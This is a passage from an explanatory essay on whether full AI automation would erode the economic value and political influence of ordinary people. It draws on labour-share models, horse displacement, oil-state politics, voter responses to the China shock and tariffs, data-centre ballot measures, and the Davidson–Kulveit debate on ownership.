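
Human-made goods are also a luxury in this example. When K is 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys none of them, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of her budget on them. Demand for human work would therefore depend on how money was distributed as well as how much the economy produced.

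#### Why the share might fall anyway

Trammell doesn't think this will keep the labour share high. Minerals, natural beaches and historical artefacts would stay scarce too, and people with more money could bid up their prices instead. Mining accounts for 1.2% of American GDP, whereas wages in arts, entertainment and recreation amount to less than 0.6%. If one of these small sectors eventually dominates the economy, there is no particular reason to expect it to be the one that relies on human work.

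Competition can also keep demand for machine-made goods high. A country's security depends on having more weapons than its rivals, so if every country doubles its weapons, each still wants more. The same can be true of hiring lawyers for a dispute or advertising against a rival firm. If the biggest spender almost always wins, spending on machines for such contests could keep growing as a share of the economy.

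Human-made goods take time to enjoy, and time is limited. Trammell illustrates this with another formula, in which L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on a human-made good and N is the quality of machine-made ones:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

An hour with the human-made good, such as a concert, is worth 1, and an hour with the machine-made alternative is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). If K is 3, the part in brackets is about 0.95. When N is 0.8, the alternative is worth 0.76 and people prefer the concert. When N is 2, it is worth 1.9, and they would stay at home even if the tickets were free. Scarcity can't support musicians' wages if nobody wants to spend an evening hearing them. Trammell thinks wages could fall to zero this way, although simpler models with full automation predict that they would rise.

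New products weaken the case further. In the concert example, people tire of machine-made goods because those goods never change. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have wrongly predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers, failing to foresee new goods such as cars and telephones. The original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, largely because other companies invented alternatives.

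Trammell also cites Hubmer's (2023) research on the United States. Richer Americans do spend more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce, and capital goods have become relatively cheap. Both changes should have supported labour's share of income, but it fell because firms kept finding new uses for capital.

That record comes from a period when most buyers cared about the product, not who made it, so it is only indirect evidence about human-made goods. People still pay more to watch human chess players than computers, although computers play far better. Trammell accepts that such preferences may last, but concludes that they will probably slow the fall in labour's share rather than reverse it. He notes that a few star entertainers could keep that share up while typical wages shrank as a fraction of GDP.

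### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a person can produce one translation or one illustration, and an AI system can produce 100 translations or 10 illustrations.

1. To make an illustration, the AI gives up ten translations. The person gives up only one.
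2. Suppose they trade at five translations per illustration. The person draws for an hour and receives five translations, when she could have produced only one herself.
3. The AI's owner gets an illustration for five translations instead of ten.

Both sides gain, and the person has work even though the AI is ten times better at drawing and 100 times better at translating.

The person earns so much in this example because there is only one AI system, and it can't translate while it draws. But AI systems can be copied. If anyone can run another copy for 50 cents an hour, ten illustrations cost 50 cents, and a person who draws one an hour can earn at most 5 cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in drawing, since translating would earn her half a cent an hour, but she can't live on 5 cents an hour. If an employer also had to spend $1 an hour supervising her, she wouldn't get the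 job.

A commenter on *What about the horses* estimates that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Trade can benefit both sides through comparative advantage, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that this doesn't guarantee a living wage or enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

The illustrator's wage is 5 cents only because copies are so cheap. If replacing her took $40 an hour of chips, electricity and robotics, she could earn up to $40 an hour. As in Restrepo's model, her wage is tied to the cost of the machinery that could replace her. The model assumes that the compute needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling. Until then, each efficiency improvement reduces the compute her work can save, so her pay falls unless each unit of compute becomes valuable enough to make up for it.

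Her living costs would fall too. If the price of everything she bought dropped as far as the price of her drawings, she would be no worse off. But food and housing require land, energy and materials, which AI can't copy and its owners would also want. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall below what people need to survive, while accepting that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. Wages would fall that far only if AI could do people's work cheaply and necessities stayed scarce. If land and energy were plentiful, even very low money wages might buy enough to live on.

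### What happened to working horses

Horses are the standard example of workers permanently displaced by machines. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars took over most of their work.

*What about the horses* recounts that critics of the comparative-advantage argument often point to horses, which must have had a comparative advantage in something too. But keeping a horse came to cost more than its work was worth. Suppose a horse did $300 worth of work a year and cost $200 to feed and stable. If a tractor reduced the value of that work to $100, the farmer would lose money on the horse, even though it could still pull a cart, and he wouldn't breed another. Building more tractors didn't help horses, because tractors could work without them.

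Many of the remaining horses are kept for riding and racing, where people wouldn't accept a machine instead. This demand is the equivalent of demand for goods made by humans. It has lasted a century since the car arrived, but it supports only a fraction of the earlier number of horses.

The comparison between human workers and horses fails in several ways. Horses did a narrow range of tasks, mainly pulling and carrying, so a single kind of machine could take over most of their work. People can learn new work, and their children can train for something else. People also own property, vote and decide what to buy, while horses depended on owners who had no reason to keep them once they stopped being useful.

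Property and votes may help people live well without work, but they don't make human labour valuable. People's ability to learn new work matters more to its value, but that ability stops being an advantage if machines can learn the work sooner.

Technology can also make people more productive, which it did much less for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* discusses a toy model in which technology that helps people competes with technology that replaces them. Suppose a person is ten times as cost-effective as a machine at some job, and her productivity grows by 2% a year while the machine's grows by 10%. The machine catches up in about 30 years. If both grew by 10%, she would keep her lead indefinitely. In this model, people can avoid the fate of horses only if technology raises their productivity about as fast as it raises that of the machines competing with them.

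### What would make labour valuable again

Labour would regain its value if machines still couldn't do some important tasks and investment had time to catch up. This is how wages recover in Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario. Nearly every recovery in the historical record also depended on work that only people could do, in places such as offices, hospitals and railways.

Past recoveries also relied on automation being slow enough for new workers to train for other jobs. Korinek and Suh's slow scenario, in which machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, roughly matches the growth that rich countries had over the past century. A slowdown in AI could again give new workers time to train, but only while there were still tasks for people to move into.

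Workers would also benefit if replacing them became more expensive. If chips or electricity became scarce, firms would pay more for workers who let them use less of either. Past recoveries didn't depend much on this, because no machine could do a nurse's or a typist's whole job at any price.

A stronger preference for human work could raise wages even after full automation, and so could reserving certain jobs for people, such as judge or priest. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". In their model, enough of them would keep labour scarce, but an economy that holds back automation eventually forgoes nearly all of the output it could have had. There is little historical evidence on whether preferences or rules could support wages for a whole workforce. Customers have long paid extra for some handmade goods, but most nurses, teachers and cooks got their jobs because no machine could do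 them.

While automation is incomplete, falling wages and new investment can eventually make people worth hiring again at good pay. After full automation, this correction stops working because more investment only adds machines that don't need people, and the wage stays at the cost of running one. Labour's loss of value would then last until compute or energy became much more expensive, or until people chose to pay for human work when they didn't have to.

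## Do people who lose economic value also lose political influence?

In democracies, people who lose economic value have not lost political influence so far. Workers who lose their jobs keep their votes, and regions that lost industries to Chinese competition helped change national policy, although the new policy didn't bring their jobs back. But no democracy has run without its people's work and taxes. The nearest thing to a test is states that depend on oil revenue, and researchers disagree about how to interpret their record.

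### Why states grant rights

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced much of the modern state to war. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that rulers needed money and soldiers for their wars with one another, so people who could supply either could bargain with them. Merchants and landowners who paid taxes wanted a say in how rulers spent the money. After the French Revolution, conscripts replaced hired soldiers, and ordinary people gained bargaining power too. Over time, they got schools, pensions and votes in return.

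Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson put more weight on the threat of revolt. In the simplest model in their *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), a rich elite runs the state, and everyone else can accept this or rebel. A revolt destroys part of the economy but leaves the rebels with the rest, so it pays when:

θ > μ

Here θ is the elite's share of income, and μ is the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy. Suppose the economy produces $100 and the elite takes $60, leaving $40 for everyone else. If a revolt would destroy $50, the rebels would end up with the remaining $50, which is more than the $40 they have now. If it would destroy $70, they would end up with only $30, so they don't revolt.

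1. In most years, people can't organise well enough to make a revolt worthwhile.
2. Occasionally a war or a slump weakens the state, and μ falls below θ.
3. The elite can then use force, promise people money, or share power.
4. People have little reason to believe the promise, because the elite can break it once the crisis has passed.
5. The right to vote is harder to take back. If force would cost the elite more than the taxes voters would impose, it extends the vote.

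Neither theory implies that every useful person gets rights. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need from them. Slaves had few rights, if any, even though the economies they worked in depended on them. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work, but they have almost no political influence. An employer can replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who organise.

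People can also keep rights after the state stops needing them for a particular purpose. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and France and Germany later did the same, without taking the vote from anyone. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians are willing to cut their benefits. These examples suggest that people's rights don't depend simply on their usefulness to the state. But these states still needed workers and taxpayers, and most pensioners had once been both, so the examples don't show what would happen if a state stopped needing nearly everyone.

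### How automation could change the bargain

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applied these ideas to automation in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). States have existed for about five thousand years, but dictatorship was the norm until democracy became common in the last two centuries. Garfinkel thought that if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

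The long record of dictatorship is weak evidence by itself, because some social changes last, as the spread of Islam and Christianity did. Garfinkel has a stronger argument, which draws on Acemoglu and Robinson. He suggests that democracy spread when it did because industrialisation made elites fear it less and made resisting it more dangerous.

Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, who could divide an estate into small farms without losing much of the harvest. Factory owners had less to fear, because a car factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefited from tax-funded schools, because they needed educated workers. Meanwhile, people had moved to cities, where they could gather in crowds. They could also stop production by striking, or refuse to serve in the army.

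Full automation would reverse most of this. Strikes would lose their force, and spending on schools would no longer make the elite richer. Most people would live on state payments while a few lived on investments, so voters would have more reason to demand redistribution, and owners would have more to lose from it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the elite's share of income would rise, which would make a revolt more attractive. But the elite would lose less by putting one down, because jailing workers wouldn't reduce output, and they would be safer still if machines could do the policing.

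von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, similarly argues that modern democracy depends on an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments and companies to stop investing in ordinary people once AI replaces their labour. They compare this to the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments and slower growth. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people, has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Suppose two governments each raise $10 billion a year from taxes and oil. The first gets $9 billion of it from taxpayers, and the second gets only $1 billion from them. If half the taxpayers in each country refuse to pay, the first government loses $4.5 billion and the second loses $500 million.

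On this view, a preference for human workers wouldn't protect every job that depends on it. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for them.

### Does oil make states less democratic?

Michael Ross tested the political side of the resource curse in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured how well a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later, after adjusting for income, religion and its earlier score. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

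Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments tax people lightly and spend generously, which reduces the pressure to share power. They can also afford larger security forces. And oil can make a country rich without moving people into the schools, cities and skilled jobs that helped earlier democratic movements organise.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, however, because a country with a weak or predatory government may depend on oil only because it failed to develop other industries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back as far as 1800, they tested whether countries became less democratic as their own reliance on oil and minerals grew, and whether they fell behind similar countries without those resources in democracy. They found no such effect over the long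 run, and some of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy. Venezuela, for example, was already a major oil exporter when it became a democracy in 1958, and it stayed democratic while the armed forces took power in much of South America.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that averaging over a long period obscures a change in who received the oil money. Foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the oil. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to differ before and after this change, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil had made democratisation less likely in recent decades. This fits the theory, because oil can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the income.

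The dispute continued. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) that oil helps dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival groups that would set up their own dictatorships. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, attribute much of the apparent global pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa.

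There is fairly good evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power, though its strength varies by period and region. There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies. If AI income worked the same way, it would do more to stop people from gaining political rights than to take rights away from people who already have them.

#### The same oil income, very different lives

Rulers with similar income from oil can treat their people differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s or earlier. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

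Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear losing power without it. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion, which gave him good reason to win people over. On this account, people can get a lot from a government that doesn't need their taxes, as long as they can threaten it. But better health care did not give Omanis the power to replace their ruler. In the terms used for gradual disempowerment, they escaped absolute disempowerment but gained little say in how the country was run.

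#### Norway

Norway found a large oilfield in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. By then, Norwegian men had had universal suffrage for about 70 years and women for more than 50. Norway also had independent courts, strong unions and a competent civil service, so no ruler could simply keep the oil money.

The state taxes oil profits heavily and saves the income in a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule in place since 2001, the government should spend no more of the fund in a typical year than its expected return after inflation, originally 4% and now 3%. On a fund worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion a year, and the rest remains for later generations.

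So institutions that exist before a windfall can control how a country uses it. That is encouraging for democracies that expect large incomes from AI, but Norway's government has always relied on its people for revenue too. Its oil fund pays for about a quarter of public spending, and most of the rest comes from taxes on wages, purchases and ordinary businesses. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't depend on its people's work, but not that it can survive on such income alone.

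#### Even oil states need people

In autumn 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah. Production fell from almost 6 million barrels a day to less than 1 million by the end of December. In February 1979, the army declared itself neutral, and what remained of the Shah's government collapsed. The Shah had enormous oil revenues and one of the strongest armies in the region, but he depended on workers to pump the oil and soldiers to obey orders.

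Every oil state depends to some degree on officials, engineers and police, many of whom have relatives among the people they govern. Oil reduces a government's need for taxpayers, but full automation might also remove its need for workers and officials. The political danger may therefore be greater under full automation than it has been in oil states.

Comparisons with oil states may also exaggerate the risk. Many oil states were poor, recently independent and undemocratic when they began earning oil income, while several of the countries most likely to earn large incomes from AI have been democracies for generations. Oil wealth also comes from a particular place that a small group can seize. AI income might be just as concentrated, but competition between developers could spread it more widely. We can therefore use oil states to identify what might go wrong, but not to estimate how likely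 it is.

### Do people who lose their jobs stop voting?

Unemployed people vote less than people with jobs, but losing a job may not be the reason. People who are young, poor or less educated are more likely to be unemployed, and they vote less even when they have work.

In a master's thesis using Norwegian records, Grøtting compared the same people at different times and found that they were more likely to vote when they were out of work on election day. Surveys can still find that unemployed people vote less than employed people if those who lose their jobs were already less likely to vote. Suppose 100 people in insecure jobs vote at a rate of 60% when employed and 62% when unemployed, while people in secure jobs vote at a rate of 80%. If all 100 lose their jobs, a survey will show that turnout is 18 points lower among unemployed people than among employed people, even though unemployment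 raised the turnout of those 100 people by two points.

Charles and Stephens (2012), in *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout*, found that when jobs and wages improve in a US county, turnout falls in elections for governor, Congress and state legislatures, but not in presidential elections. They suggest that people with jobs have less time to follow politics, so they know less about the less prominent elections and skip them.

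However, other American data, covering about 85,000 layoff notices, suggest that fewer people vote in counties with large announced layoffs, because Republicans lose more votes than Democrats gain. The effect of job loss on turnout probably depends on the country, the election and what the parties offer. But none of this evidence suggests that displaced workers abandon politics in large numbers.

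Most of these effects are also short-term, so they provide little evidence about people who haven't worked for twenty years or a generation that never expects to work.

### From votes to policies

Voting gives people influence only if politicians respond to it. Even then, the resulting policy may not solve the problem voters wanted it to address.

In *Importing Political Polarization*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) examined how American voters responded to the China shock. They compared congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to Chinese imports. Between 2002 and 2010, turnout among registered voters rose 2.6 percentage points more in the more exposed district than in the less exposed one. The average rise across districts was 3.3 points. The more exposed district's chance of electing a Republican also rose by 11.8 points more.

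Yet the Republican share of the vote barely changed. The party seems to have gained votes in close districts, where a few votes can change the winner. Suppose two districts have 100 voters each, and Republicans fall from 60 votes to 55 in the first but rise from 49 to 51 in the second. Their total falls from 109 to 106, but they now win both seats instead of one. The estimates for different kinds of district are imprecise, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

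Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where most residents belonged to minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Donations from liberals and conservatives grew, but donations from moderates did not. Autor and colleagues call the evidence for this realignment "strong though not definitive".

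Members of Congress from exposed districts also responded. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that representatives of both parties became more likely to vote for bills that restricted trade. The change was about twice as large in competitive districts as in safe ones, which is consistent with representatives worrying about losing their seats.

Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found a similar response in Europe. In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), they reported that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union. People appeared to respond to the condition of their whole region, not just to their own losses. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), they found more support for nationalist and radical-right parties in exposed regions across Western Europe.

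Voters in these British regions were on the winning side of the referendum, and the government carried out the result. But leaving the EU did not in itself restrict Chinese imports or replace the lost factories. The displaced regions influenced a major national decision that did not directly address the cause of their losses.

#### Tariffs that won votes but not jobs

In 2018 and 2019, the United States raised its average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21%. One of the government's stated aims was to bring back manufacturing. *Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) compared commuting zones whose industries got a lot of protection with zones whose industries got little. Through 2023, the tariffs did not raise employment or earnings in the protected zones.

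Imports from the targeted countries fell, and sales by protected American industries rose, at least at first. But at least half of the increase in sales came from higher prices, and firms increased their spending on machinery by much more than their spending on wages. In the first two years, the tariffs raised income in the average zone by about $157 per person, and roughly two-thirds of that went to owners of capital.

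The tariffs are also a partial test of whether lost jobs return when import competition eases. These jobs did not return, but China retaliated with its own tariffs, firms may have doubted that the protection would last, and the old factories had often been closed for a decade.

The tariffs were more successful politically. Autor and colleagues estimate that, at the average level of protection, they added 0.81 percentage points to Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in the 2020 and 2024 elections. The standard error implies a plausible range of about 0.1 to 1.5 points. If the central estimate is right, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 without the trade war but still won the presidency, with a margin of about 4,000 votes in Pennsylvania. That calculation assumes that the trade war won no votes in places it didn't directly affect, which can't be tested by comparing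 places.

Earlier studies of the 2018 congressional elections found that Republicans lost votes in areas exposed to other countries' retaliatory tariffs. Autor and colleagues attribute the difference between those findings and their own partly to their use of later elections and more detailed industry data.

The next table divides zones by how much competition they faced from China between 2000 and 2007. It shows the predicted effects of the tariffs, the foreign retaliation and the subsidies that American farmers received as compensation.

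| Average effect (percentage points) | Zones with more Chinese competition | Zones with less |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | +1.07 | +0.46 |

Autor and colleagues conclude that voters in the zones harder hit by import competition rewarded Trump for confronting China. But those zones also got more than twice as much tariff protection, which could by itself explain most of the difference in votes. The table therefore doesn't clearly show that the same tariff won more votes there.

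There is better evidence that voters weren't simply mistaken about the benefits. People in zones protected by the tariffs were no more likely than others to report that their incomes had improved. In a national poll in August 2019, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% agreed that American consumers were paying for them. Many people seem to have valued a government that took their side, whether or not it made them better off.

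That is a form of political influence, but it gives politicians only a weak reason to find policies that work. The influence also came late. The tariffs arrived 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so a factory worker who was 45 when imports began to surge was 62 by then.

### Data centres on the ballot

American voters have used the ballot against the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

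Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that the data centre industry won only one of these votes, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Elsewhere, voters chose bans or restrictions, or opposed data centres in non-binding votes. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville and Urbana banned all data centres, while Sunbury and Defiance banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

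Many of the results were lopsided. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that several Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. She also reports that political groups backed by AI investors and executives spent millions on the year's elections with little success. Political spending by the AI industry doesn't yet reliably overcome opposition from voters.

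The voters who rejected data centers had not lost their economic value, so these votes can't show whether people who do lose it would keep their political influence. The voters also weren't mainly voting about jobs. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) emphasises electricity costs, land use and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution.

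A local ban can work well against those problems, because it keeps the noise and the demand for power out of town. It does much less to protect jobs, because the developer can build somewhere else and an accountant in Granville can still lose her work to an AI system running in a data centre a thousand miles away.

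## Could people win back economic leverage after losing it?

People could probably win back economic leverage if they still had other kinds of power, such as votes, property or the ability to disrupt the economy. The loss would become irreversible only if these also weakened before people used them. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Research on displaced workers offers parallels for some of them, but no whole population has lost its leverage in this way. Much of the case therefore rests on argument rather than direct evidence.

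### What could stop a recovery

#### Rivals that don't wait

A company that has people approve every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour the second company, partly because copying an AI system is much quicker than training a person. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human workers, but they have few equivalent costs for AI. States face similar pressure from one another, especially over weapons.

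Suppose two rival firms each make $10 million a year with human staff. If one automates, it makes $12 million and the other makes $6 million. If both automate, prices fall and each makes $8 million. Each firm makes more by automating, whether or not the other does, so both automate and make $8 million, although both would have preferred to stay at $10 million.

A rule that bound both firms would solve this, and a government could also shift taxes from wages to machines. A binding rule is harder to establish between countries, because each must be able to check that the other is complying.

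Handloom weaving is the closest historical parallel. Once power looms had spread, an employer who kept paying hand weavers well would have struggled to sell the cloth. But the pressure to automate depends on how much competition a firm faces. AT&T, which had few rivals, replaced its telephone operators only gradually. There is little sign yet that firms without AI are losing ground, since many of the Danish firms that use it don't find it profitable.

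#### Skills that nobody learns

If fewer people train for jobs they expect AI to take, employers will have to rely on AI even if they would have preferred people. Society can reverse this by training people again, but only while somebody can still teach them. Suppose a profession whose members work for 40 years stops recruiting. After 20 years, half of its members have retired, but the youngest are in their forties and can still train successors. After 40 years, all of them have retired and no working members are left to teach.

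*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls the point of no return a "reversibility threshold". Beyond it, rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than using AI that no institution would choose to do it. The paper does not identify where this threshold lies for any real institution.

In past cases, people usually benefited when the young stopped learning a dying trade, because other work was available. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators learned to type, and nobody later needed the operators back. Losing a skill would be more dangerous if people needed it to check what AI was doing or to take over from AI.

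#### Money that buys political power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that make people economically unnecessary can also influence the governments and public opinion we might expect to restrain them. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could similarly use their profits to oppose the taxes or regulations that would restore people's leverage, and grow richer as a result.

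Limiting political spending or breaking up dominant companies could weaken this mechanism. The evidence from displaced regions is fairly encouraging, since areas hit by Chinese imports gained influence over national trade policy while falling behind economically. The AI industry also suffered defeats in the data centre votes of November 2026 despite its political spending. But those voters still had their own incomes, and most had grown up in a society where people made the important decisions.

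A later generation might not want that arrangement back. In the model in *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), people hold one of two opinions, and a minority is firmly committed to the first. Once that minority is large enough, everyone else adopts its opinion. Shrinking the committed group afterwards doesn't restore the second opinion, because nobody is left to argue for it. Real societies keep dissenters and written records, so such a complete change seems unlikely, but the model shows how an opinion can outlast the pressure that spread it.

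#### Support that comes with dependence

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying people an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would help, but argue that it moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on payments from a government that, funded by AI companies, no longer needed their taxes, and this would give the government leverage over them.

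Suppose one person earns $40,000 from an employer and another receives $40,000 from the state. They can buy the same things, but the worker can look for another job if her employer treats her badly, while the other person has no alternative to the state. Protecting the payments in a constitution would help, as would giving people assets of their own.

Retirement benefits, which probably helped areas hit by Chinese imports, are the best parallel in the displacement research to a whole population living on state payments. Pensioners have not become powerless by depending on these benefits. But workers expect to receive the same benefits one day, so pensioners have allies with economic leverage. If nearly everyone lived on state payments, people would have few such allies and might end up like Oman's people, with good public services but little say in government.

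#### Security forces that don't refuse orders

People who have lost every other kind of leverage can still revolt. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government that relies on human soldiers and police can't badly mistreat the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated weapons would weaken both of these restraints on government, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

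A law could require human officers to approve the use of force, or divide control of automated weapons between several institutions. People would need to secure such rules early, because it would be hard to force them on a government that already had obedient machines and didn't fear strikes.

Displacement research is of little help here, since every displaced worker it covers lived under a government with human police. Studies of how people won the vote are more relevant. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that the possibility of violence helped extend the vote in Britain. But they argue that part of the elite also expected to benefit, because a larger electorate would push politicians to spend on public services instead of favours. Aidt and Franck, in *How to Get the Snowball Rolling and Extend the Franchise*, studied the parliamentary votes on the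 Reform Act of 1832 and found that the threat of revolution affected supporters and opponents of reform differently. So fear of revolt was probably not the only reason elites shared power, and losing that fear might not be enough to make them take power back.

### How a temporary loss could become lasting

Under all five mechanisms, the further people's position falls, the harder it is to recover. A simple model with two stable states shows why that matters, though it is only an illustration and all its numbers are invented.

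Let x be people's influence, from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as they have now). Each year, AI reduces x by s points. If x is at least T, people can get policies that win back some of their influence. If x is below T, those with more power use that power to take away the rest.

x(t+1) = x(t) + r − s(t), if x(t) is at least T

x(t+1) = x(t) − d − s(t), if x(t) is below T

Here r is what people win back each year and d is what they lose to those with more power. Influence ranges from 0 to 100. Suppose T is 40, r and d are both 5, and AI pushes influence down by 15 points a year until the push stops.

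| How long the push lasts | Influence when it stops | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 | Returns to 100 in 10 years |
| 6 years | 40 | Returns to 100 in 12 years |
| 7 years | 30 | Falls to 0 in 6 years |

The seventh year leaves people with too little influence to recover, even though it is no worse than the sixth. Stopping the push no longer helps, because the decline continues without it. This is hysteresis, and in the model people also have no means left to reverse it.

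Outside help could still reverse it. If an ally added 10 points a year, influence would rise from 30 to 40 in two years, and people could then recover without help. If the ally waited until influence had fallen to 10, the help would have to last six years. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) describes similar behaviour in physical systems such as ice sheets. Removing the pressure doesn't restore a system that has already tipped, but tipping takes time, so a system can sometimes cross the threshold briefly and still return.

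This result holds only if there is a threshold. Suppose instead that people won back a tenth of their remaining loss each year, however weak they were. Starting from 30 after the push had stopped, they would reach about 76 in ten years and 91 in twenty, so the loss would be long-lasting but reversible.

Nobody has measured such a threshold for political or economic influence. The record on displacement doesn't show whether one exists, because displaced workers and regions have always belonged to larger societies that could help them, the equivalent of an ally in the model. If everyone lost influence at once, they might have no ally.

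### Would people still own the machines?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose their economic power just because they lost their wages. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. If AI did all the work, the economy would still produce income, and that income would go to the owners of capital.
2. AI systems don't own property by default, so the owners would be people.
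3. Even if AI systems could earn wages, firms could copy them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to about the cost of running them.
4. If AI systems still earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

People would then still receive close to 100% of income even if labour's share fell to zero. People wouldn't need to understand the new economy to invest in it, because they could have AI manage their money.

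This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole must lose its income, but it applies much less to people who own very little. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1% of American households held a little under a third of household wealth in 2025, and the poorer half held about 2.5%.

Suppose 100 households share $10 million of income, all of it from capital and divided the way American wealth is. The richest household gets about $3 million. The poorest 50 get $250,000 between them, or an average of $5,000 each. If the economy grew tenfold, they would average $50,000 each, which might be enough to live on, but they would still receive only 2.5% of all income. Their actual share would be even smaller, because much of their wealth is in homes and cars, which wouldn't earn them a share of AI profits.

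Davidson accepts that economic power would become very concentrated. Not everyone can buy the most valuable assets. One commenter on his essay pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would favour the few people allowed to invest rather than AI systems.

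#### Property needs someone to enforce it

Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people who lived on income from either would rely more on its goodwill. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state, and asked why replacing wages with investment income would change that.

Full automation would remove the insurance that wages provide against the failure of property rights. A worker whose savings are stolen or confiscated can still earn next month's rent, but someone who lives entirely on investments has no other income if those are taken.

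People can also receive an income without controlling its source. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the Middle Ages, the king had a large say in what customs duties his officials collected and how he spent them. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to the money. Shareholders might end up in a similar position if AI systems made all the decisions at their companies.

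#### Who decides what people want?

Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture as well, because companies have to produce what their customers will pay for. He accepts that some AI products will exploit people's weaknesses, but he argues that the people exploited will visibly do badly and that others will copy those who are doing well.

Kulveit thinks this treats people's wants as fixed, when they come largely from the culture around them. If AI produced most of what people read and watched, it could change what they wanted to buy or vote for. For example, he says anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money can still influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. But a company that earns money from attention may produce whatever holds people's attention, even if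 none of its shareholders would choose the result.

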